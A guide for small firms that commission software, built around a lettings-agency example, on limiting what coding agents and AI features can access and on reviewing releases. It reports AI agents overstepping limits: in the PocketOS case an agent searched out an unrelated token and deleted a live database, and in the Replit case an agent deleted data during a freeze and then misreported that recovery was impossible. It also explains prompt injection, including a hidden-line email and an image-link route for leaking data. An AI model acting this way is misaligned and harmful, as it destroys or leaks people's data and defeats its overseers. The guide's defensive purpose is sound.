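# AI security for small firms that commission software: limiting access and human review before release

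## The firm, its developer and the two places where AI gets access

Commissioned software is software that one organisation pays another to write, usually because no product on sale meets its needs. Small firms order it too, often from a freelancer or a developer with a handful of staff. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now be involved at two points. The developer may build the software with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software and can run commands. The finished product may also contain an AI feature, which calls an AI model while the firm uses the software, for instance to sort emails or answer customers. Both need access to be useful, and both can do damage with that access, either by mistake or because an outsider has tricked them. For a small buyer, AI security therefore depends largely on what these systems can access and who reviews the software before release.

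### A lettings agency orders a repair system

Suppose a lettings agency with twelve staff manages 400 rented homes. Tenants report repairs by email to a shared mailbox, and two members of staff spend much of each morning turning the messages into work orders for plumbers and electricians. The agency asks a two-person developer for a repair-request system. Its AI feature will read each email, work out which property and fault the tenant means, judge how urgent the job is, and draft a work order. Someone at the agency will then read the draft and send it.

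The repair system needs tenants' names, addresses and phone numbers. It will soon hold more, because tenants writing about a boiler also mention when they will be away, where the spare key is, or that there is a newborn or a sick parent in the flat. The agency keeps landlords' bank details, tenants' references and rent records in a separate property database and accounts package. The repair system doesn't need this data, but a developer in a hurry could easily connect it to either one.

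Holding this sort of data is normal for a small firm. In Australia, 92% of small businesses hold personal or sensitive data, and only 26% feel confident that they can protect it, according to *Too small to be a target* (2026), a study by auDA, which runs the country's internet domain. In the UK's official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs with the Home Office, 19% of businesses in administration or real estate said they held personal data without protection such as encryption, compared with 14% of all businesses.

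### Who controls what

The agency's owner decides what the system is for, which data goes into it and which staff may log in. She pays the bills and cannot read code.

The developer writes the software and in practice has most of the technical access, including to the code and the hosting account. Quite often the developer also has access to the agency's mailbox, because it had to be connected to the software.

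A hosting company rents out the computers that run the software and its database. It controls the machines, the backups on offer and what each key to the account permits. If a command to delete a database arrives with a valid key, the hosting company's systems will generally carry it out, and they have few ways to check whether the developer, a thief or a coding agent sent it.

The AI provider receives the text of each tenant's email, runs the model and returns a draft, so it has some control over how the model behaves and how long the text stays on its computers. It has none over what the agency's software does with the draft. The coding agent also depends on an AI provider, possibly the same one, but normally through the developer's own account and on terms the agency has never seen.

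Credentials connect all these parties. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system. Any person or program that presents one gets all the access it allows. A credential for the whole hosting account is convenient for the developer, but it also gives full access to anyone who finds it.

A careful developer also keeps two versions of the software running. The live system holds the real data and serves the agency's tenants. The test copy is separate and holds invented tenants with invented leaks, so a mistake there only wastes time. A release happens when new or changed software starts to run on the live system. The agency will have one release at the start and another for every correction or added function.

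A backup is a copy of the data from which the firm can restore what it has lost. DSIT reports that 88% of UK businesses have some kind of backup. But a backup only helps if it survives the accident that destroys the original data. If the same credential can delete both the database and the backup, one bad command may remove both.

### The coding agent, during building and maintenance

A coding agent works on the developer's computer or in an online service. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs it to see whether it works and tries again. To do this, it uses whatever access the developer has given it, and sometimes access the developer didn't mean to give, such as a password left in a file. This access matters even if the agency's product contains no AI. It still matters after delivery, because the developer will probably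 use the same agent for each later repair.

AI can hurt the agency in two ways. First, a coding agent with access to the live system can damage real data during a routine task, as in the deletion at the software company PocketOS. Second, the code it writes can contain security flaws. ICAEW's *Cyber* (2026), a news round-up from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes the case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The security firm Wiz found that a wrongly configured database let outsiders read and change its contents. It exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens (a kind of credential), 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The site's owner had stated publicly that he wrote none of the code himself. The case shows how a person can release a working product whose code nobody has read. It does not show that AI writes worse code than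 people do, since human programmers also leave databases open.

The AI tools may themselves give attackers access. ICAEW also reports a demonstration in which a security researcher, working with a BBC journalist, broke into a platform that builds software from plain-language requests. He could edit the code of a game the journalist was making there, and he got from the platform into the journalist's computer without the journalist installing or clicking on anything. The agency's security therefore depends partly on any developer's laptop that holds client credentials, though the owner may not have been told this.

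### The AI feature, once the software runs

The AI feature runs every day from release, mostly with no developer watching. The credentials that the developer built into the software determine what it can access. In the repair system, they might let the feature only read the shared mailbox, or they might open every mailbox in the agency, with permission to send and delete, because the developer kept the first setting that worked.

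Large suppliers get this wrong too. In February 2026 a bug made the chat function of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that works across Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs, summarise confidential emails despite their sensitivity labels. ICAEW reports that Microsoft fixed the bug and said no user saw anything they lacked permission to see. If that is right, users' existing permissions limited the harm when the labels failed.

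An AI feature that reads messages from the public is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the AI treats text from an outsider, for instance in an email or a web page, as an instruction. This works because the model receives the developer's directions and the tenant's email together, as text, and cannot reliably tell which words are instructions and which are only material to work on. For example, an email about a dripping tap could end with a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to send the phone numbers of everyone in the building to a certain address. If the AI feature can look up tenants and send email, that line could be enough to leak the list. If it can only read that one message and fill in a draft, the attacker gets at most a false work order, which a member of staff may well notice.

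The developer can instruct the AI to ignore such lines, but the AI may not follow the instruction. An enforced limit is a restriction that another system imposes, such as a mailbox credential that does not permit sending, so it holds whatever the AI does. Coding agents have the same problem because they read web pages, error reports and other people's code.

### Three practices, and who carries them out

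Larger organisations had to manage powerful access long before AI, because employees and ordinary programs have it too. Three of their practices also apply to AI. They find out a system's reach, meaning everything it can read, change, send or delete with the access it has, intended or not. They cut that reach to what the task needs, which is called access minimisation or, in security texts, "least privilege". They also hold a release review, in which a named person who can refuse the release checks new or changed software before it goes onto the live system. Excess access is also a concern in official advice on AI. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) notes that joint guidance on AI agents from the cyber security bodies of five countries includes "privilege" among the risks.

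In a large organisation, a security team decides who and what gets access, reviewers check code they did not write, and analysts watch the live systems for odd behaviour. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026), a trade-press article, describes the usual image of such a company, with its own security operations centre and a seven-figure budget. A firm of twelve can't afford this and has too few people to separate these roles.

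The official survey gives some idea of who does the work instead, because its interviewers asked for the person with most responsibility for cyber security. In firms with 10 to 49 employees, that was most often a general office manager (26%), another kind of senior manager (18%) or the chief executive (14%). Very few had anyone in an IT role. About 64% of these firms pay an outside security provider, but the contract determines whether that provider would ever look at a commissioned repair system. Among large businesses, 91% use security monitoring tools or monitor what users do, compared with 48% of businesses overall.

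Still, these practices are somewhat familiar to small firms. DSIT found that 73% of businesses restrict administrator and access rights to particular users, which applies access minimisation to staff. Fewer know what they are protecting, since only 29% keep a written list of their most critical data, systems or assets.

### What the surveys show about small firms and AI

DSIT asked businesses about AI for the first time in the 2025/2026 round. The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 UK businesses by telephone and online between August and December 2025. It picked them at random, leaving out sole traders and firms with no IT, and weighted the answers to match the business population. The sample included 507 small businesses (10 to 49 employees) and 1,154 micro businesses (under 10). The lettings agency would be in the first group and its developer in the second.

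Interviewers asked which of several statements best described the organisation's use of AI tools, "at any level and for any task". DSIT says they could add that this included tools such as ChatGPT and anything the firm was developing itself. Of all businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, which together make up the 31% in DSIT's combined figure. A further 19% had no active plans to adopt AI but might one day, and 45% thought it was not relevant to them.

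The survey asked only the 31% of businesses interested in AI whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" from it. Of these, 24% said yes. Another 38% said they "may" introduce such practices within twelve months, which DSIT's main report describes as planning to, a stronger commitment than the answer they chose. The remaining firms included 31% of this group who had no plans. About 7 in every 100 UK businesses (24% of 31%) are therefore interested in AI and have some security practice for it.

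The 24% is a rough figure, and it doesn't show how many firms have limited what an AI system can access. The question went to under a third of the sample, so the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, based on a simple calculation from the survey's effective sample size. The group also includes firms that were only considering AI, and it would be little cause for concern if they had no safeguards yet. On the other hand, a "yes" could mean as little as a memo asking staff not to paste client details into a chatbot.

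AI adoption rises with business size. DSIT puts it at 39% of medium businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 45% of large ones, but its chapter on AI gives no separate figure for smaller firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 97% of the businesses the survey represents, so their rate must be about 20%, close to the overall rate.

That was in late 2025, and other surveys give higher numbers. In June 2026 the national statistics office, ONS, found that 28% of businesses with fewer than 10 employees and 49% of those with 250 or more used at least one AI technology. Among all businesses with 10 or more employees, around 35% did, up from around 12% in September 2023. The gap with DSIT's figure may be partly real growth and partly wording, as ONS asks about "AI technologies" and DSIT about "tools". ITPro's *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption* reports a much higher figure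 from Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses and says 88% of small UK firms use AI regularly. Intuit has an interest in the answer, so the official figures, which come from random samples, are the safer guide.

All of these surveys cover a business's own use of AI, so they probably miss its use by developers the business hires. Before ordering its repair system, the lettings agency could have truthfully told DSIT's interviewer that AI was not relevant to it, while the developer who maintained its website had a coding agent working on the live site. An owner would find out only by asking the developer, and just 22% of small businesses formally review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers.

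## Knowing what an AI can touch

If the agency's owner asks her developer about AI, the developer will probably say what it is for, such as that the coding agent fixes bugs and the AI feature drafts work orders. Even if accurate, this can leave out most of what she needs to know, because an AI can do damage with any access it has, even access its job doesn't require.

### What counts as reach

An AI system can usually reach more than its task requires, because it also has access that nobody meant to give it. For example, if a coding agent corrects a spelling mistake on the login page from a laptop that holds a key to the live database, it can reach that database for as long as the job lasts.

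An AI feature can also have more access than its developer believes, since people forget about keys and misread what they permit. Its past behavior doesn't reliably show what it has permission to do either, because a feature that has read 5,000 emails and deleted none may have been allowed to delete them all along.

The powers to read, change, send and delete are worth listing separately because they do different kinds of harm. Reading exposes private data, though a leak also requires some way for the data to get out. Changes are the hardest to notice, because a wrong phone number in a tenant's record looks much like a right one. Nobody can recall an email sent to a stranger. Deletion is easier to notice, and a good backup reverses it. Many systems offer all four powers in a single setting with a name like "full access", and the owner can learn very little from that name.

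Direct reach comes from credentials that someone gave the AI on purpose. Indirect reach is whatever the AI can get to from there. A file it can open may contain a password for another system. One account may also lead to another. For example, if the hosting company sends password-reset links to the agency's shared mailbox, an AI that reads the mailbox can read the links. Indirect reach also includes a backup stored with the original.

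To find indirect reach, the developer lists everything the AI can open, searches each item for further keys and links, and adds whatever those open. The developer then searches the additions in the same way until there is nothing new to add. The five-country guidance on AI agents also extends beyond the AI itself to risks from components, integrations and downstream use, according to the New Zealand cyber security centre's page on it, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*.

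### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted its live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

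The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy, when login details failed to match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to get round the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of storage. It needed a key for this, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers find the software. It also allowed much more, including the command that deletes volumes on the live system. He says nothing warned him of this when he created it. The agent sent that command, and Railway's system deleted the live database without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest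 backup he could still recover was three months old.

On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS also restored the old backup, so its customers could work again, but with large gaps in their data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane refers to a "30-hour timeline" and doesn't say when the software came back, so the length of the outage is uncertain.

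On the Sunday, the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, reports that both he and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the data was restored "apparently in full".

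Railway published its own account four days after the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's system carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse it. Railway has since applied the same delay to deletion commands from programs.

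The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that this token covered the whole account, but that narrower ones existed for a single project or a single environment, such as the test copy. He conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. But the narrower tokens he lists mainly limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so it is unclear whether PocketOS could have had one limited to managing domains. On backups, he said Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

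When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Anthropic or from Cursor, which makes the coding tool. Leib wrote that ABC News had asked both companies for comment.

Neither account is neutral. The founder was angry with two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers, while Railway had a reputation to protect and its own AI products to sell. They were in dispute, so their agreement on the token, the command and the missing confirmation is good evidence for those facts. The founder is the main source for the routine task, the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose.

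The agent's written "confession" is much weaker evidence. When the founder asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism notes that the founder's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable. Live Science explains that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents sometimes write what will please the user. The conversation probably already contained the command, the rules and a request for an explanation, from which a model could write a plausible apology whatever had caused the deletion. For the same reason, an owner can't find out what an AI can access by asking it.

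An AI agent's access includes whatever it can find, as well as what a firm means to give it. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when some critics thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access, the founder answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He may well be right about what he intended, but the agent could reach the live database as soon as it could open the file with the token in it.

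There are other cases like this one. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran further commands anyway. Information Age also reports on a February 2026 preprint in which university researchers gave AI agents access to files, email and other online accounts. Some of the agents disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. These cases don't show how often such things happen at a firm like the agency, but they are enough to make it worth recording what an AI can access.

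### A one-page access list

An access list records what an AI can reach, in terms the owner can understand. The example below is not an official form. Each row covers one AI and one system it can get into, so the same AI appears several times. The entries show what the agency and its developer might find on a first attempt, before anyone has removed any access.

| AI and system | Credential | Powers | Whose data | Who can feed text to the AI | Can the agency undo the act? | Who can cut access |
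|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: test copy | Developer's test login | Read, change, delete | Nobody's (invented tenants) | Developer; authors of web pages and code it reads | Yes, the developer rebuilds the copy | Developer |
| Coding agent: hosting account, with live database and backups | Token in a file on the developer's laptop | Read, change, delete | All tenants | Developer; authors of web pages and code it reads | Only from a copy outside the account | Developer; hosting company |
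| Coding agent: shared mailbox | Password left in a file after setup | Read, change, send, delete | Tenants and contractors | All of the above; anyone who emails the agency | Deleted mail for a limited time; sent mail never | Owner |
| AI feature: shared mailbox | Permission from the first setup | Read, change, send, delete | Tenants and contractors | Anyone who emails the agency | Deleted mail for a limited time; sent mail never | Owner |
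| AI feature: repair database | Database password in the live system | Read, change | All tenants | Anyone who emails the agency | Partly, from last night's backup | Developer |
| AI feature: AI provider | Key to the developer's account | Send email text for processing | Tenants who report repairs | Anyone who emails the agency | No | Developer; AI provider |

The developer has to fill in the credentials and powers. The owner can fill in much of the rest and is better placed to say whose data is at stake. In the third row, for example, she may know that tenants' emails to the shared mailbox include where they leave their spare keys, which the developer has never had reason to think about.

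The column on who can feed text to the AI shows where prompt injection could come from. The coding agent's rows are easy to get wrong because only the developer gives it tasks, but anyone who wrote something the agent reads belongs in the column too.

The undo column should list only remedies that the agency or its developer can carry out, or that a supplier has promised. Railway had copies of the lost data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still couldn't find out whether it could be recovered. A firm in that position has to act as though the data is gone.

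In the last column, the agency should name who can cut off each kind of access. If strange emails start going out from the shared mailbox on a Saturday, the owner can cut off the mailbox herself as long as she knows which setting to change. Only the developer can withdraw the database password, so the list should also name someone to call when the developer is on holiday.

The owner should read all the rows for one AI together before deciding which powers to remove, because powers that might look acceptable alone can be more dangerous in combination. The leak in the dripping-tap example requires two powers, since the AI feature would look up the phone numbers in the repair database and send them from the shared mailbox.

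### What a first list misses

A list that people write from memory will contain their mistakes. If PocketOS had made one the day before the deletion, the entry for the token would probably have read "add and remove domains", because the company's founder wrongly believed that was all it could do. The developer should therefore copy the powers from the provider's permission settings and write "unknown" where those are unclear. An unknown power is best treated as full access until someone has checked it.

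There are also credentials that nobody remembers. A previous freelancer may have created one to move the agency's website, or the developer may have made one for a service trial and saved it in a folder of old projects. Such keys often keep working for years, and only a search will get them onto the list, because nobody will think to mention them in a discussion.

Plug-ins and linked tools are another gap because they have their own access. The hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach of this kind in April 2026. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026), an attacker first broke into Context.ai, a small AI company whose tool a Vercel employee had used with a work Google account. The attacker used the tool's link to take over that account, then used the account to get into some of Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker could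 read environment variables (settings that a hosting system passes to software) that Vercel had not marked as sensitive.

According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Vercel said that the tool's link to Google was part of a broader compromise that may have affected hundreds of the tool's users at many organisations. The attacker used access that the tool already had, and these reports don't attribute the breach to any decision by an AI. A thief who breaks into the company behind an AI could therefore get whatever that AI can reach.

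The agency could easily end up with a similar link. An employee tries an assistant that sorts her inbox, clicks "Allow", and forgets about it a week later. The assistant may keep its access until someone withdraws it, even if she changes her password. Each linked tool, and each plug-in the developer adds to the coding agent, needs its own row, with its maker noted beside the credential.

Staff may also use AI tools that the firm has never approved, often called shadow AI. Linking a tool to a work account gives it continuing access, which the agency's email administrator can usually see in a list of connected apps. Pasting text into a chatbot is harder to trace because it involves no credential that a search could find. The chatbot can read only what the person pastes, but a pasted message from a tenant about a spare key is then in a personal account that the agency can't inspect or close.

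The simplest way to find out which AI tools staff use is to ask them, and they are more likely to answer honestly if they don't expect a reprimand. The owner might ask which tools have saved them time this month and what they put into them, then either add each tool to the table or ask staff to stop using it. A ban with no alternative could push the same work onto personal phones, so it is probably better to name one tool that staff may use and the data they must keep out of it. Approval doesn't make a tool safe, though. Vercel's attacker would have had the same way in through an approved tool with the same access.

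The developer's own use of chatbots is also worth discussing. Developers often paste error reports into a chatbot to find out what went wrong, and an error report from the live system can contain a tenant's name and address.

### How the developer checks the list

The developer starts by searching for stored keys in the laptop's files, the hosting settings, old messages that contain passwords, and the code. The search includes earlier versions of the code, because a key removed last year is usually still in the history. Programs called secret scanners look for text in the format of known keys, but they can miss an ordinary password, so searching for words such as "password" and "token" is also worthwhile. Giving this job to the coding agent is unwise because it might send every key it finds to the AI provider in its working text.

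The developer then looks up what each key permits. If the provider's settings are vague, a harmless trial can help. For example, a key for the test copy should fail when the developer uses it to view one record on the live system. Nobody should try a delete command on live data. Testing one harmless action also does not show what else the key allows.

The next source is providers' access logs, which may show when someone created a key, when it was last used and what it did. They are a good way to spot a key that nobody recognises or that has been idle for a year. But a log records only past use, and a key may allow more than that. The log for PocketOS's token might have shown only domain changes until the afternoon of the deletion. A log also may not show who was acting. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the agent's request just like one from a person's command or an automated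 script, because the token was valid.

If nobody can explain what a key is for, the developer can withdraw it and see what stops working. It is best to withdraw one key at a time, on a quiet morning, with a replacement ready in case the repair system fails. Some jobs run only once a month, so a week without complaints doesn't prove that the key was unnecessary. The developer should also send a harmless request with the withdrawn key to check that the provider refuses it.

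## Limiting what an AI can touch

Access minimisation means removing powers that an AI has never needed, and checking its access list will usually reveal some. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called this principle "least privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error, which is also true for coding agents. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre, and the other agencies behind the five-country guidance apply the principle to AI agents, warning firms never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. One of their examples of excess is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

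### Instructions and enforced limits

If the developer says the coding agent "isn't allowed" to touch the live database, the owner should ask what would happen if it tried. The limit is enforced if the database would reject the agent's credential, but the developer may only have instructed the agent not to touch it.

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. During a "code and action freeze", when nothing on the live system should change, the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) in Fortune. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version. He recovered the data manually.

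Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this should never be possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its tools for restoring earlier versions. Replit was also working on a mode that would let the agent plan and chat without changing the code.

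The freeze seems to have been an instruction, since nothing outside the agent stopped the command. Separate databases can enforce a limit. An agent with a credential only for the development database can't delete live records, even if it ignores its instructions.

Instructions still have some value. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 544 simulated workplace tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three ordinary and three needlessly powerful. For instance, a model could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools failed on the first call with a temporary error and worked on the second.

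With a neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a needlessly powerful tool in 16.0% of tasks. An instruction to follow least privilege cut this to 4.8%, and the model also completed more tasks. The same instruction cut a large Qwen model's rate from 77.2% to 53.5%. A small Qwen model used the powerful tools in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked, but in 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed at first. The agent at PocketOS had also looked for another key after a login problem. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that firms still need to enforce limits on access, because a model that usually chooses the weaker tool can still choose the stronger one.

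### Why cutting reach works

The argument for access minimisation has three premises:

1. Nobody can foresee every mistake an AI will make, or every way an outsider could manipulate it.
2. An AI's reach sets an upper limit on the damage it can do directly.
3. A developer can cut that reach without stopping the AI's work.

If all three are true, cutting reach protects the agency even from failures that nobody has thought of.

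There is good evidence that AI failures are hard to foresee. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 ordinary requests, each paired with five prompt injections. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases with one way of running the agents and 79.05% with another. Models also take more access than they need when no one is attacking them. *FORTIS* (2026), which tests for this, found that models asked to deal with several items tend to pick a tool that covers everything instead of using a narrower tool several times.

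Better models will probably fail less often. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a model to avoid using excess authority and cut such use by 6.99 percentage points, but they say this training does not replace permission checks and isolation. A low failure rate can also be misleading because an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent fifty would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

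The second premise is close to true by definition, but in practice the limit can fail if the access list is incomplete. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that there are almost limitless ways to get data out, including loading an image or offering a link. For example, a hostile email might lead the AI feature to put an image in its draft work order, with a tenant's phone number hidden in the image's web address. When a member of staff opens the draft, the browser requests the image and sends the number to the attacker's server, even though the AI feature has no permission to send email. The developer can close this route by showing drafts as plain text, without images or links.

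An AI can also do harm indirectly. Staff who believe a false work order from the AI may send a plumber to an empty flat. Code that the coding agent writes on the test copy will later run on the live system, with that system's access. Limiting an AI's access therefore can't replace a review before release.

Whether an AI can still do its work with limited access depends on the job. The repair system's AI feature has one narrow task and never needs to delete an email. A general assistant that handles whatever its user asks is harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance what it will need. The coding agent is somewhere in between, since it can do most of its work on a test copy, but some faults appear only with real data. The developer then has to reproduce those faults with invented records, which takes time, and a developer under pressure may be tempted to restore the agent's full access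 for the day.

### What the developer can change

Each AI should have its own account instead of using the developer's or the office manager's. That way, it doesn't inherit a person's permissions, the owner can shut it off without locking anyone out, and the logs show which actions came from the AI. The developer still has to restrict the account's permissions, because a separate account with full access doesn't limit what the AI can do.

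The coding agent should work on a test copy of the software that contains only invented data, so its mistakes can't damage tenants' records. Developers sometimes fill a test copy with last month's live data because it is realistic, but this gives the agent every tenant's phone number.

**Read-only access** prevents an AI from corrupting or deleting anything in a system. It would prevent a repeat of the Replit deletion, but it does little against leaks, because the AI can still leak data it can read.

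**Narrow and expiring keys.** A key can be limited by where it works, what it permits and how long it lasts. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so a key that a freelancer left behind two years ago would no longer work. Expiry doesn't help while the key is still valid, and the agent at PocketOS needed only seconds to do damage. Some providers don't offer keys limited to a single action. In that case, the developer should treat the key as giving full access and keep it away from the AI.

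**The coding agent should run where there are no live credentials.** The developer can run it in a container or virtual machine, a closed-off space on the computer that contains only the project's files, and keep the keys to the live system outside. PocketOS's agent would not have found the token if it had been run this way. If the hosting service automatically releases every code change, the agent could still alter the live system by editing a file, so the developer should turn automatic release off or require a person's approval.

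To prevent an AI from deleting the backups, the agency can keep a copy with a second provider, under a login that neither AI has. The live system can add new backups there but not delete old ones. This protects against permanent loss but not theft. The developer should restore a backup once to make sure it works.

**Restricted internet access.** A coding agent needs to contact its AI provider and download some standard code, but it rarely needs the whole web. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises firms to block connections by default where possible and list the ones they allow. This makes it harder for the agent to send data out and keeps it away from many pages that could contain prompt injections. The agent could still send data out through an approved site that accepts uploads.

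The centre also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that test set-ups they had thought were isolated were not, so a firm has to check that a set-up is isolated. The agency's developer can check this by trying to open an unlisted website and view one record on the live system from inside the closed-off space. Both attempts should fail. The developer should repeat the check after changing the set-up.

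### The agency's access list, before and after

The table below applies these measures to the agency's first access list.

| AI and system | Powers before | Powers after | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: test copy | Read, change, delete | Read, change, delete | No limit needed, as the data is invented |
| Coding agent: hosting account, with live database and backups | Read, change, delete | None | The agent runs in a closed-off space without live keys, and the developer has withdrawn the old token |
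| Coding agent: shared mailbox | Read, change, send, delete | None | The owner has changed the password |
| AI feature: shared mailbox | Read, change, send, delete | Read one new mailbox, for repairs only | Mailbox permissions |
| AI feature: repair database | Read and change all tenants' records | Read property addresses, add draft work orders | A separate database account |
| AI feature: AI provider | Send email text for processing | Send text from repair emails only | The AI feature can open no other mailbox |

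The owner has to change the mailbox password, not just delete the file that held it, because the agent or its provider may already have a copy. She should also have the hosting company send password-reset links to her own mailbox, which neither AI can read.

The new repairs mailbox keeps the AI feature out of the agency's other correspondence, and the feature can no longer read the table of tenants' phone numbers. When a staff member approves a draft, ordinary code looks up the tenant's number and adds it to the work order. Even if the AI feature follows the hidden line in the dripping-tap email, it can't read the list of numbers or email it to anyone.

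Some risk remains. The AI provider still receives whatever tenants write about their keys and holidays. An attacker can still cause a false work order, and the coding agent can write bad code. The staff lose nothing, because the AI feature still reads each repair email and drafts a work order. The developer loses some convenience, mainly because they must do each release without the coding agent.

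### When an AI feature reads private data and outside text and sends messages

After three months, the agency might want the repair system to answer tenants by itself, for example by telling them that a plumber is coming on Tuesday. The AI feature would need access to tenants' records, emails from anyone who writes in, and permission to send replies. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker could email an instruction that leads the AI to collect tenants' data and send it to the attacker.

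He is sceptical of products that claim to detect such attacks. They often advertise that they catch 95%, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine AI tools to avoid having all three properties together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based on three properties an agent can have: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduces Meta's wording, says an agent should have no more than two of these within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person's approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

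Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing data as well as sending it. An agent that outsiders could trick into deleting a database would break Meta's rule even if it couldn't send any data out. But Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too generous because the rule only addresses prompt injection. An agent that reads no outside text but can change the live database could still delete it by mistake.

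For the agency, each property leads to a different design if the developer removes it.

Removing outside text would mean replacing emails with a web form where tenants choose the room and the fault from menus. An attacker would then have nowhere to write an instruction. This is very safe, but it leaves the AI little to do, and adding a box for "anything else we should know" would give attackers a place to write instructions again.

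Removing all private data is difficult because the tenant's email is itself private. The developer can limit the AI's access by giving it one email at a time, with no access to other tenants' records and no memory of earlier messages. A fixed program then sends the answer only to the address on file for that tenant. A hostile email could at worst produce a strange reply about its own contents. If the developer later adds a memory so that the AI can learn from past repairs, one tenant's details could end up in another's reply.

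If the agency removes the AI's power to send, it returns to its original design, in which the AI drafts replies and a person sends them. A middle course is to let the AI choose one of six standard replies, while ordinary code fills in the appointment and sends the message to the tenant's address on file. The AI can still choose the wrong reply, but it can't add a phone number or pick the recipient. This is probably the agency's best choice, since most replies about repairs are similar.

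The coding agent can have all three properties too, since it reads outside text, may see client data and can often use the internet. Having it work on a test copy with invented data removes most of the private data, provided it can't reach any live credentials, and restricting its internet access leaves fewer ways to send data out.

### Tests of permission limits

When an AI needs to read private data, read outside text and act on its own, developers can have a separate program check every action. The program sits between the AI and its tools, compares each request with a set of rules, and refuses what the rules don't allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) argues for this, pointing out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorized to do there.

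In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a check of this kind. A language model first writes rules for the user's task, such as permission to send a chat message only to Alice. The program blocks any request that matches no rule. As the task goes on, the language model may propose new rules, and a logical test determines whether each proposal narrows or widens the AI's powers. Proposals that narrow them take effect automatically, but those that widen them need approval.

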